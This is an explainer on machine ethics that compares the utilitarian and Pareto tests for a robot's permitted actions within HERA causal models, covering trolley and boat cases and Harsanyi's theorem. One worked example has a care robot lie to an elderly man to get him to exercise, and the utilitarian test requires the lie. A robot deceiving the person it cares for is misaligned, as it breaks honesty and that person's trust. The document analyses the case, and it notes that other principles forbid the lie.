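# Utilitarian and Pareto tests for choosing a robot's action when the consequences are known

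## How a robot's choice is written as a causal model

Machine ethics is the study of how computers and robots can take right and wrong into account when they choose what to do. One of its more tractable problems is to determine which actions a robot is morally permitted to take when it has a finite list of options and knows the consequences of each.

A permissibility test sorts the robot's options into permitted and forbidden, without necessarily ranking them. An option is one course of action together with everything that would follow from it, so standing still is an option too. Two such tests have long histories in moral philosophy and welfare economics. The utilitarian test permits an option only if no alternative has a greater total utility, where utility is a number that measures how good or bad something is. The Pareto test, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, forbids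 an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Before a program can apply either test, someone has to write the choice down in a form the program can check.

Assuming that the robot knows the consequences removes a large difficulty. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, work through the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without her permission. If he takes it, there is a 0.6 chance that both of them live, a 0.15 chance that Hal dies anyway, a 0.15 chance that Carla dies for want of it, and a 0.1 chance that both die. With each death counted as −10, taking the insulin scores

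0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5,

which is not the value of any of the four things that could actually happen. Under certainty none of this arises. Each option has one outcome, and nobody has to decide whether to judge a gamble by its average, by its worst case or in some other way. It is a strong assumption but a common one: according to Kolker and colleagues, most existing systems in machine ethics either make it or maximise expected utility.

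However, knowing the outcomes with certainty does not determine how much each one matters. The −10 for a death is stipulated, and would be even if Hal knew exactly who was going to die.

### The parts of the model

A format for choices of this kind comes from Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, who call it a causal agency model. It is a simplified version of the causal networks of the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, in which every variable is either true or false. A model has six parts:

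- action variables (a1, a2 and so on), one for each thing the robot can do, including doing nothing;
- consequence variables (c1, c2 and so on), such as "the man dies";
- structural equations, one for each consequence, which fix whether it occurs, given the actions and the other consequences;
- utilities, which are whole numbers, positive for good and negative for bad;
- the options, each of which makes exactly one action variable true;
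- for each action, the set of things the agent intends by it.

The model includes intentions for a different principle, double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect of a good action but never as a means to it. Neither the utilitarian test nor the Pareto test uses the intentions.

The formal definition assigns utilities only to variables, but the worked examples also assign them to negations, so "the man dies" can have a utility of −1 and "the man does not die" a utility of +1. Utilities therefore belong to literals, meaning variables or their negations. The utility of several literals together is the sum of their separate utilities. This is a kind of moral assumption, since it means that two losses together can never be worse than the sum of the two, unless the modeller adds a variable for the combination.

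In the equations, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". For example, c3 := a1 ∧ ¬c2 means that c3 occurs exactly when the robot performs a1 and c2 does not occur.

The equations must not be circular if they are to give a definite answer. Suppose the rule for c1 were c1 := c2 and the rule for c2 were c2 := c1. Then c1 and c2 could both occur or both fail to occur, and choosing an action would not settle which. If the second rule were c2 := ¬c1 instead, no assignment would fit the rules. Lindner and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that no chain of dependence lead from a variable back to itself. They say that one variable depends on another if, for some setting of all the remaining variables, flipping the second would flip the first.

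Once circular dependencies are ruled out, the consequences can be sorted into levels. Choosing an option sets every action variable. Level-one consequences depend only on actions, so their values can be calculated first. Level-two consequences depend on level-one consequences, and possibly on actions too, and so on upwards. At each level, every variable on the right-hand side of an equation already has a value, so each consequence gets exactly one value.

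Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give a domestic example that shows the levels at work. A smart home can switch on the lights and can try to evacuate the people inside. It is dark and there is a fire. Their rules, slightly shortened, are:

- lights on := turn lights on
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt ∧ people can see
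- people are safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger

Take the option of attempting an evacuation and leaving the lights alone. At level one the lights are off. At level two nobody can see, because there is no daylight either. At level three nobody leaves, although the house has told them to, and at level four nobody is safe. If the house does both things, all four consequences come out true. The engineer never wrote "an evacuation in the dark fails" anywhere; it follows from the rules. (Since an option contains exactly one action, doing both has to count as an action in its own right. Dennis and Fisher's program builds four options here: lights only, evacuation only, both, neither.)

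### The trolley and the boat

Two models from Lindner and colleagues show most of the differences between the tests. Both describe, in a few lines, cases that philosophers have debated for decades.

In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Let a1 be throwing the switch and a2 refraining. Let c1 be "the one person dies" and c2 "the five die". The equations are

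c1 := a1
c2 := ¬a1.

Both consequences are at level one. Each life counts as one unit of utility, so the utility is −1 if the one dies and +1 if he lives, and −5 if the five die and +5 if they live.

In the boat case, a boat with four people aboard is too heavy and about to sink. If the crew throw the heaviest man into the sea, he dies and the other three survive. If they do not, the boat goes down and all four drown. It is tempting to copy the trolley model, with one variable for the death that throwing causes and another for the deaths that refraining causes. Lindner and colleagues reject that as a mistake, because it would hide the fact that the heaviest man dies either way. They use three consequence variables: c1 for "the ship sinks", c2 for "the heaviest man dies" and c3 for "the three others die". With a1 for throwing him overboard and a2 for refraining, the equations are

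c1 := ¬a1
c2 := a1 ∨ c1
c3 := c1.

The causal model in this example has two levels. At the first, whether the ship sinks (c1) depends on whether the crew throw the man overboard (a1). At the second, the man dies (c2) if either a1 or c1 is true, and the other three die (c3) if c1 is true. If the crew throw him overboard, the ship stays afloat and only he dies. If they refrain, the ship sinks and all four die. The man's death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the other three have a combined utility of −3 and their survival +3. The ship has no utility of its own, so its loss matters only through its effect on the people aboard.

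| Case | Option | What holds | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Throw the switch | The one dies; the five live | −1, +5 |
| Trolley | Refrain | The one lives; the five die | +1, −5 |
| Boat | Throw the man overboard | The heaviest man dies; the three live | −1, +3 |
| Boat | Refrain | The heaviest man dies; the three die | −1, −3 |

The third column shows the important difference. In the trolley case, each option spares somebody whom the other kills, but in the boat case, refraining spares nobody. A model with the wrong variables can omit this difference even if every sentence in it is true.

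The utilities are much harder to justify than the equations. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) notes that modellers usually count survivors in trolley cases. In other cases they tend to prefer happiness or well-being, and different measures of these can give different answers. The models also don't represent individual people. "The heaviest man" appears only in the meaning of c2, so if another variable stood for some benefit to him, nothing in the formalism would connect the two. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation because some principles depend on whether a person who is harmed also gets something in return.

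They do offer a way to represent a robot that is sure of the consequences but unsure of their value. The robot holds several models with the same causal structure but different utilities, and gives each a probability. Their example, taken from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that can either bake a cake or kill three people and does not know whether cakes are good or whether deaths are good. That gives four models, each starting with probability 0.25. The robot then watches how people react. It assumes that they praise a thing with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is not, and condemn it with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 if it is not. When somebody praises a cake, the probability of each of the two models in which cakes are good rises to 0.40, and that of each of the other two falls to 0.10.

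By the utilitarian test, the robot's confidence that it may bake is still 0.50, because baking a good cake is the wrong choice if killing would be better. Its confidence rises to 0.80 only when it sees somebody condemn a death. These observations inform the robot about values but don't change its equations. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that a human has to build the causal model in advance and that the robot cannot revise it in new circumstances. That objection still applies to the equations, and Lindner and colleagues leave learning about causes to future work.

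### HERA, IMMANUEL and the earlier utilitarian machines

The software that reads these models is HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". Its core is a model checker, a program that checks whether a logical formula is true in a given model. Each ethical principle is written as one or more formulas, and HERA determines whether an action is permissible by checking whether they hold. The 2017 version included the utilitarian and Pareto tests, double effect and a rule against doing harm. A year later its developers added a version of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, described in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). The library has since moved to GitHub, in Python and Prolog versions, and course material such as the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* still uses it.

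Lindner and colleagues built the robot IMMANUEL to try HERA out on people. It discusses dilemmas but does not act in them. The checker returns both a verdict and the conditions that an action meets or violates, so IMMANUEL can explain its judgements, using sentence patterns from a database. For instance, it can tell someone that the principle of double effect forbids a lie because the lie would be a bad means to a good end.

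Lindner and colleagues offer three reasons to give a robot several principles, even though the principles may contradict one another. First, a plan that passes several tests may be acceptable to more people. Second, when the tests disagree, the robot can hesitate, show that it is unsure and ask a human. Third, designers can give different robots different moral outlooks. The second reason seems the strongest, because it does not require anyone to know which principle is right. The first is a conjecture, and it is weaker when the tests share inputs. If a modeller marks a bad consequence as good, the utilitarian and Pareto tests can both give wrong results.

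Earlier machines used a single principle. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe their program Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each action, the user lists the people it would affect and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect on each would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is, at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two figures for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total, or all such actions if there is a tie. An action that would probably annoy one person a little (−1 × 0.8) and might delight another (2 × 0.5) scores +0.2. A 2005 symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005) lists a paper from the same group and one on a more ambitious design, a household robot that would mop floors, make tea and watch for strokes. Cloos (2005) sketched this robot on paper in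 *The Utilibot Project*. It was to choose the action that maximised expected utility for its user's health, on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. The first Utilibot would have looked after only one person, so it had nobody else's welfare to add. Version 3.0 was to be the first to include a second person in the calculation.

Anderson and colleagues soon abandoned the single principle because it could permit killing one person to save five. They turned to a set of duties that can override one another, and to MedEthEx, a medical program that learned from four training cases how to weigh three such duties when a patient refuses treatment. Other machines still added utilities. Among the 48 ethical machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed, nearly all that judged by consequences applied the utilitarian rule to each act separately. Reinforcement learning, in which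 a program learns from numerical rewards, also tends toward utilitarianism when designers use the rewards to teach ethics, according to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). Kolker and colleagues keep utilitarianism as one of several theories that a planning program can use.

A service robot from 2026 uses a much-changed version of the idea. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is guiding Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to a pharmacy. Each user has given the robot a profile that ranks reasons for precedence from 1 to 5. Alice's claim scores 4 + 3 = 7 under her own profile, and Bob's scores 2. Her claim scores 5 + 3 = 8 under Bob's profile,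 and his scores 4. Both profiles favor Alice, so the robot stays with her. In simulation, the robot settled such conflicts within 1.5 seconds. It adds scores only within a single profile, never across the two. When neither profile gives precedence to the other user, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

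## The case for permitting only the options with the greatest total utility

Let U(w) be the total utility of the consequence literals that hold in option w. The utilitarian test permits w exactly when

U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every available option w′.

Because the sign is ≥ and not >, options that tie for the greatest total all pass.

In the trolley case, throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4. In the boat case, throwing the heaviest man overboard scores −1 + 3 = 2 and refraining scores −1 − 3 = −4. The bystander must therefore throw the switch, and the crew must throw the man overboard. Only the differences between the totals matter. The heaviest man's death contributes −1 to both totals in the boat case, so the verdict would be the same if it counted for −100.

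### The robot that lies

Lindner and colleagues also model a choice closer to a household robot's working day. The robot looks after an elderly man, Mr Smith, and is supposed to get him to exercise and eat well. He has no wish to. The robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is false, but it works. With a1 for lying and a2 for refraining, the equations form a chain:

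- c1 := a1 (Mr Smith has a false belief)
- c2 := c1 (he is motivated)
- c3 := c2 (he exercises)
- c4 := c3 (he is healthy)

The false belief has a utility of −1, health +5 and ill health −5. Lying has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining has −5, so the robot must lie. The two options would tie only if the false belief had a utility of −10.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself could attach the −1 to the action a1 instead of to the false belief. But the test as they define it adds up only consequences, so the −1 would drop out of the sum and the lie would score 5 instead of 4. With the −1 on the false belief, the test would forbid the lie if the robot could also persuade Mr Smith to exercise with a true story, because that option would score 5.

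The calculation leaves out why the robot acts and how it gets its result, so it makes no difference whether Mr Smith's false belief produced his health or merely accompanied it. In the model, the belief is a means to his health. If c1 is set to false by hand and the rest is recalculated, he is no longer motivated, does not exercise and is not healthy. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health, meaning that he would not be healthy without it. The principle of double effect forbids the lie for this reason.

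The utilitarian test also ignores whether the robot causes a harm or lets it happen. Lindner and colleagues build that distinction into their models by giving refraining no direct consequences, so it can allow harm but never cause it. Double effect then yields no verdict on refraining. The utilitarian test treats refraining like any other option and forbids it in all three cases. Lindner and colleagues consider this dangerous because a robot that only maximises utility may cause considerable harm whenever doing so produces the greatest total. A utilitarian would reply that the outcome for the five people on the track is the same whether the bystander kills them or lets them die.

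### What utilitarians say in its favour

The oldest argument for the test is that everyone counts equally. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states this idea as a principle of impartiality, which says that an outcome gets neither better nor worse when people merely trade places in how well off they are. The trolley model satisfies this principle because swapping the person on the side track with one of the five leaves both totals the same.

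However, this is because the modeller gave each life one unit, and addition works just as well with unequal numbers. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise this problem in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* when they discuss the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Another research team used the responses to infer how much utility people implicitly place on saving, say, a young person rather than an old one. Such numbers record what people prefer, which is not necessarily what is good. If a culture placed less value on members of a minority, a car that used its numbers would also give their lives less weight.

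Utilitarians can also point out that their test can compare any two options, because totals are numbers and either one is greater or they are equal. Any finite list of options therefore includes at least one whose total no other exceeds, so the robot always has something permissible to do. In the trolley case, where the Pareto test permits both of the bystander's options, the utilitarian test permits only one.

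Another argument for the utilitarian test is that an engineer can check its answer. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues note that economists and decision theorists have long treated utilitarian ethics as an optimisation problem. They add that explicit rules allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program reasons as intended, whereas a system that has learned its morality from examples may offer no explanation of its choices. This is a good argument for explicit rules but a weak one for utilitarianism, because double effect and the Pareto test are also explicit and HERA checks them in the same way. Fisher and colleagues also say that common-sense morality is arguably not utilitarian. And because a proof covers only the reasoning, it cannot establish that −1 was the right number for a false belief.

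### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this explains why the robot should add up people's utilities. A rule that chose the option whose worst-off person does best would also count everyone equally, compare every pair of options and give an answer that an engineer could check. Jeremy Bentham said to sum up an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), finds no attempt in his work to justify the summing.

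By the middle of the twentieth century, economists of Pareto's school had discredited the naive version of adding up people's utilities. Abram Bergson proposed to replace the sum with a social welfare function, which could be any function that suited a person's ethical views. The economist John Harsanyi started from this proposal in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and argued that a few modest premises imply that this function must be a sum of individual utilities.

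The premises concern lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the premises in terms of what is good for people, where Harsanyi spoke of what they prefer:

- for each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory;
- the moral ranking, by how good the lotteries are overall, obeys it too;
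- if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is a Pareto principle for lotteries. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. The first two are that any two lotteries can be compared, and that if lottery A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third is that mixing the same chance of another lottery into two lotteries does not change which is better. The fourth is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse. Given these axioms, one can assign each outcome a number so that a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers.

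According to the theorem, if all three premises hold, the individuals' utilities can be scaled so that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when its sum of individual utilities is greater.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so let a banana be worth 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. Suppose, for example, that an apple is worth 0.8 to Ann, meaning that a certain apple is as good for her as a 0.8 chance of a banana and a 0.2 chance of a coconut. Likewise, suppose that a strawberry is worth 0.5 to Bob. On the moral scale, let giving them both bananas be worth 1 and giving them both coconuts be worth 0. The problem is to find x, the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

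Now consider two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. In lottery L, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives each of them a coconut. In lottery M, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, so L and M are equally good for her. Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both, so L and M are equally good for him. By the Pareto premise, L and M are equally good overall.

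The value of L is half of x, since a coconut each is worth nothing. The value of M is half the value of (apple, coconut) plus half the value of (coconut, strawberry), with Ann's fruit written first. Doubling both sides gives

x = value of (apple, coconut) + value of (coconut, strawberry).

The value of an outcome for two people has split into a term for Ann and a term for Bob. To find Ann's term, note that Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, so the moral ranking must follow hers. Therefore (apple, coconut) is as good as a 0.8 chance of (banana, coconut) and a 0.2 chance of a coconut each. If w is the moral value of (banana, coconut), Ann's term is 0.8w. Similarly, if v is the moral value of (coconut, banana), Bob's term is 0.5v. Hence

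x = 0.8w + 0.5v,

which is a weighted sum of their utilities.

### Why a robot with certain options needs lotteries

The test is justified with coin tosses, even though the robot knows what each option will bring about, because a ranking of certain outcomes for one person gives only their order. If all anyone knows is that health is better for Mr Smith than illness, then 5 and −5 represent this no better than 500 and −2, and the modeller can make a sum of such numbers come out almost any way. Comparing lotteries fixes the relative spacing between the numbers, so the robot's numbers must also make sense for gambles, though it never has to take one. The −1 for the false belief then means that being healthy but deceived (4) is exactly as good for Mr Smith as a 0.9 chance of being healthy and undeceived (5) and a 0.1 chance of being ill and undeceived (−5), because 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.

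Lotteries also split the value of an outcome between Ann and Bob, and critics of the theorem have concentrated on this step. *Harsanyi's trick*, a sceptical essay, points out that the premises together make the average value of two outcomes equal to the value of the average outcome. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Bob 1 and the other 0. Each expects 0.5, so by the Pareto premise the toss is as good as 0.5 each for certain. But the toss is also as good as the average of its two outcomes, which are equally good if Ann and Bob count equally. So 0.5 each is no better than 1 for Ann and nothing for Bob. Anyone who thinks the equal outcome is better must reject one of the premises, although each looks harmless alone. A reader fairly objected that one could call any proof a trick on those grounds, but the essay does identify the premise to question.

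Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that a critic can accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes and reject it for lotteries. A robot that knew all the consequences could then satisfy the principle in every choice it faced without maximising total utility. This seems to be the most serious obstacle to applying the theorem when the consequences are known.

Marcus Fleming gave another argument for adding utilities in 1952, which Harsanyi endorsed and which uses no probabilities. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which outcome is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. Using a small gain for Ann as the unit, we can divide Bob's holdings into steps that each matter morally as much as that gain, and do the same for a third person, Cat. We can then use one of Bob's steps to divide the rest of Ann's holdings. By separability,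 a step keeps its value whatever the other people have, so we can rank outcomes by counting steps. The argument needs at least three people, and an egalitarian may well reject the premise, because how far Ann is behind Cat might affect how much a gain to Ann matters.

Harsanyi's version also has a practical drawback. According to the forum post *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, it requires precise information about both welfare and probabilities, which people facing real choices often lack. Only the objection about welfare applies to a robot that already knows the consequences.

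### Why the weights stay open

The premises of the proof allow any positive values of w and v that add up to 1. The sum must be 1 because a banana each is worth 1.

The choice of weights can change which option the robot must take. Suppose one option gives Ann 0.8 and Bob 0.2, while another gives Ann 0.3 and Bob 0.6. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 0.50 and 0.45, so the robot must take the option better for Ann. With weights of 0.4 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob, the totals are 0.44 and 0.48, so it must take the one better for Bob. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online explainer, compares this weighting to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more.

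The theorem can use a plain sum because rescaling Ann's or Bob's utilities removes the need for weights. But choosing how much to rescale each person's utilities is the same decision as choosing the weights. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Under the principle of impartiality, exchanging Ann's and Bob's levels of well-being always leaves an outcome equally good, so the same scale must apply to both of them. In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, with that person's tastes. The observer still has to decide how being Ann with a banana compares with being Bob with one. Both approaches presuppose interpersonal comparisons, which are themselves controversial.

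### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that even if everyone agrees on the weights, Harsanyi had not arrived at utilitarianism. Weymark formalised the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being, whereas Harsanyi's utilities represent how good lotteries are for a person. These utilities rise whenever well-being rises, but not necessarily in proportion to it.

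Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by supposing that the utility of each level of well-being is its square root. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total well-being is 10 and their total utility is 2 × √5, or about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total well-being is still 10, but total utility is √10, or about 3.16. Harsanyi's premises can all hold here, yet the resulting view is prioritarianism, on which a gain of a given size matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

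For some robots, it would make no difference whether the modeller entered amounts of well-being or the utilities that the theorem calls for. In the trolley case every loss is one life, so any scale that counts each life the same favours throwing the switch. The difference matters when the robot must choose between a large gain for one person and smaller gains for several others. Entering amounts of well-being in that case may give the wrong answer.

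Harsanyi responded to the objection by accusing Sen of wanting to choose policies by a sum of utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare, which he thought an elaborate camouflage. Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed the point, though perhaps for a principled reason. If a quantity is meaningful only when there is a way to measure it, then choices between gambles provide a way to measure welfare, and it is unclear what else Sen could have meant by welfare. Sen was content to rely on introspection. In an imaginary dialogue, he has his spokesman say that the numbers simply reflect his views about people's levels of welfare and the gaps between them. Greaves finds both Harsanyi's reliance on measurement and Sen's reliance on introspection inadequate.

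One reply to Sen is that utility does rise in proportion to well-being. This follows from what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. But the hypothesis also implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is just as good as keeping what one has, which Broome concedes looks implausible at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the hypothesis indirectly. They suggest that, given impartiality, the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone, and that neutrality seems the least arbitrary choice. This is rather weak support, because a mild aversion to risk shared by everyone would fit the premises equally well.

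Greaves instead argues that Sen had no definite quantity of welfare to appeal to. She compares welfare to the size of boxes. Someone who says that one box is twice as big as another might mean the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume, and until they choose a measure, there is no fact about whether they are right. She argues that talk of well-being was similar before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but not exactly what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi's utilities give that comparison a meaning, and once people adopt it, his conclusion is utilitarianism.

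However, there are ways other than lotteries to construct a scale of well-being. Health economists sometimes ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match a large benefit for one person. That method assumes that well-being adds up across people, which is the point at issue. They also ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which assumes that well-being adds up over a lifetime. A more general method is to rank exchanges. If going from A to B is as good for someone as going from B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C. This method makes neither assumption, and it may produce a different scale from the one that lotteries produce. If it does, and its scale captures what people mean by well-being, Sen's objection stands.

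Broome replies more boldly that ethical judgements about whose benefit counts for more help determine how large each benefit is. The total of everyone's good then equals the overall good because of what the quantities mean. Nebel, a philosopher, quotes this reply in a forum comment but disagrees, preferring an independent way to compare people's well-being. Broome's view is also of little use to a programmer who wants to add up numbers to find out which option is best. Weymark returned to the dispute in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still did not think their proposal met the objection.

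A modeller can avoid some of this difficulty by deriving utilities from preferences over lotteries, as in the calculation with 0.9 for Mr Smith. If Harsanyi's premises are true and the weights are right, the weighted sum of these utilities ranks the options correctly, whether or not it measures total welfare.

### Total utility as one condition among several

Total utility can be one test among several, though utilitarians usually treat maximising it as the whole of ethics. In HERA's version of double effect, one of the five conditions is that an action's direct consequences have a total utility above zero. The lie to Mr Smith meets that condition, but double effect still forbids it because of the means.

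Kim and colleagues propose three necessary conditions for an ethical action, and say that even these may not be enough. The agent's reasons must be ones that everyone could act on, the action must respect other people's autonomy, and it must maximise utility. Their utility condition, simplified for an agent who knows the consequences, is that A is permissible only if

for every action A′, if E(A′), then u(A) ≥ u(A′).

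Here u is total utility, and E(A′) means that A′ is available and meets the other two conditions. This condition compares an option only with alternatives that satisfy E, whereas the utilitarian test compares it with every alternative. An option that does not satisfy E therefore cannot make the others impermissible, however great its total utility.

When several options remain, total utility can still be used to choose between them. Kim and colleagues give the example of a car trying to join a busy road. Pushing in may be acceptable where drivers expect it and make allowances for it. Where nobody expects it, pushing in could cause an accident, so waiting for a gap has greater expected utility and the car must wait.

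The condition that everyone could act on the same reasons works differently. Their example is someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for these reasons, shops would tighten their security and he could not get away with it. The same argument seems to apply to Mr Smith's robot, whose reason for lying is that the lie will motivate him. If every care robot told this story whenever it would help, people would stop believing it. The condition therefore rules out the lie before the robot compares total utilities, and refraining, at −5, is the only option left. If maximising total utility were the only principle, the same utilities would require the robot to lie.

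Autonomy can also settle a case before utility is considered. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard might cause a collision, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues conclude that not braking violates the pedestrian's autonomy, while braking does not violate the other driver's because it need not lead to a crash. Braking is then the only permissible option, so there is no need to calculate total utility. They distinguish this from a trolley case, where harm is certain either way. By the same reasoning, throwing the switch and refraining would both seem to violate somebody's autonomy. If so, the bystander would have no permissible option, which can never happen under the utilitarian test alone.

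## The case for forbidding only the options that another option dominates

The Pareto test forbids an option only if another option dominates it, meaning that the other is better in some respect and worse in none. It compares the options one respect at a time, without adding anything up. In economics, the respects are usually how well off each person is. In HERA, they are the consequence literals that have a utility.

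### The three conditions

Call a consequence literal good if its utility is above zero and bad if its utility is below zero. As Lindner and colleagues define it, option w dominates option v when three conditions all hold:

1. every good consequence of v is also a consequence of w;
2. w has a good consequence that v lacks, or v has a bad consequence that w lacks;
3. every bad consequence of w is also a consequence of v.

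The Pareto test permits an option if and only if no other available option dominates it. The table shows whether acting dominates refraining in the boat and trolley cases.

| Condition | Boat: throw the man overboard | Trolley: throw the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Every good consequence of refraining also follows from acting | Yes: refraining has none | No: the one man lives only if the bystander refrains |
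| Acting has a good consequence that refraining lacks, or refraining has a bad one that acting lacks | Yes: the three live only if the crew act | Yes: the five live only if the bystander acts |
| Every bad consequence of acting also follows from refraining | Yes: the heaviest man dies either way | No: the one man dies only if the bystander acts |

In the boat case, throwing the man overboard dominates refraining, so the Pareto test forbids the crew to refrain. In the trolley case, the test permits both throwing the switch and refraining, because neither dominates the other. Refraining does not dominate because the five live only if the bystander throws the switch.

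The second condition has two halves because a modeller may not count survival as a good. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues mention that survival could have a utility of 0, since it does not improve on a person's present state of being alive. Neither option in the boat case then has any good consequences. Throwing the man overboard still dominates refraining, because only refraining has the death of the other three as a bad consequence.

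Kuhnert and colleagues count a literal as bad if its utility is zero or less, while Lindner and colleagues require it to be below zero. As written, Kuhnert and colleagues' definition would reverse their verdict on the boat. "The ship does not sink" has zero utility, so it would count as a bad consequence of throwing the man overboard. Refraining lacks that consequence, so the third condition would fail. But when they work through the case, they list the man's death as the only bad consequence of throwing him, so "zero or less" is probably a misprint for "below zero".

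In the case of Mr Smith's robot, lying meets the first two conditions for dominating refraining, because lying has one good consequence, his health, and refraining has none. Lying fails only the third condition, because it gives him a false belief. Refraining does not dominate lying, because it leaves him ill. The robot may therefore choose either option.

### Why nobody should choose a dominated option

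Suppose some people share a basket of fruit and could exchange pieces so that some of them enjoy their fruit more and nobody enjoys it less. Miller (1998) uses this example in *Pareto principle* to explain the principle, under which they should keep exchanging until no such improvement is left. It is hard to think of a reason to stop earlier, since some people would then go without a benefit they could have had without harming the others.

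The same argument applies to a robot that takes a dominated option, because it makes things worse in some respect and better in none. In the boat case, three people could object to refraining, and the crew could not reply that refraining spares somebody else. Kuhnert and colleagues call the Pareto test a "principle of moral rationality" and say that choosing the worse option would be irrational and therefore impermissible.

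The step from "irrational" to "wrong" needs some defence, because not every irrational choice is morally wrong. Someone who turns down a free dessert he would have enjoyed is at most foolish. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* discusses whether the principle has any moral force. It quotes Sean Ingham, who writes that economists typically find Pareto optimality indisputable, but it also reports that a reviewer insisted the principle concerns efficiency and has no normative merit. The gap between irrational and wrong is narrower for a robot, because the robot has no welfare of its own in any of these models, so any welfare it wastes is someone else's.

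One can still reject the verdict in the boat case by denying that the model includes everything that matters. Being thrown overboard may be worse for the heaviest man than drowning with his companions, in which case the model needs another variable. Or he may have a right not to be thrown even if it leaves him no worse off, which is a deeper objection to the Pareto principle itself.

The other main argument for the test is that it needs little information, because it uses only the signs of the utilities and not their sizes. Two modellers who agree on which consequences are good and which are bad will get the same verdicts, even if one thinks a false belief is trivial and the other thinks it nearly as bad as illness. The test also doesn't require anyone to compare one person's gain with another's loss, so it would still work if such comparisons turned out to be meaningless.

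However, this test is very sensitive to the signs of the utilities. The modeller can change the utility of Mr Smith's false belief from −1 to −1,000 and the test still permits both lying and refraining, but if the modeller changes it to 0, lying dominates refraining and the robot has to lie.

Ignoring the sizes of utilities also makes the Pareto test very permissive. In the example where the robot does not know whether cakes or deaths are good, both are bad in one of the four models, with a utility of −1 for the cake and −3 for the three deaths. Each option has a bad consequence that the other lacks, so neither dominates, and the Pareto test permits the robot to kill three people to avoid baking an unwanted cake. After the robot has seen somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a death, its confidence that killing is permissible is 0.20 under the utilitarian test and 0.36 under the Pareto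 test. The difference of 0.16 is the probability it still gives to the model in which cakes and deaths are both bad.

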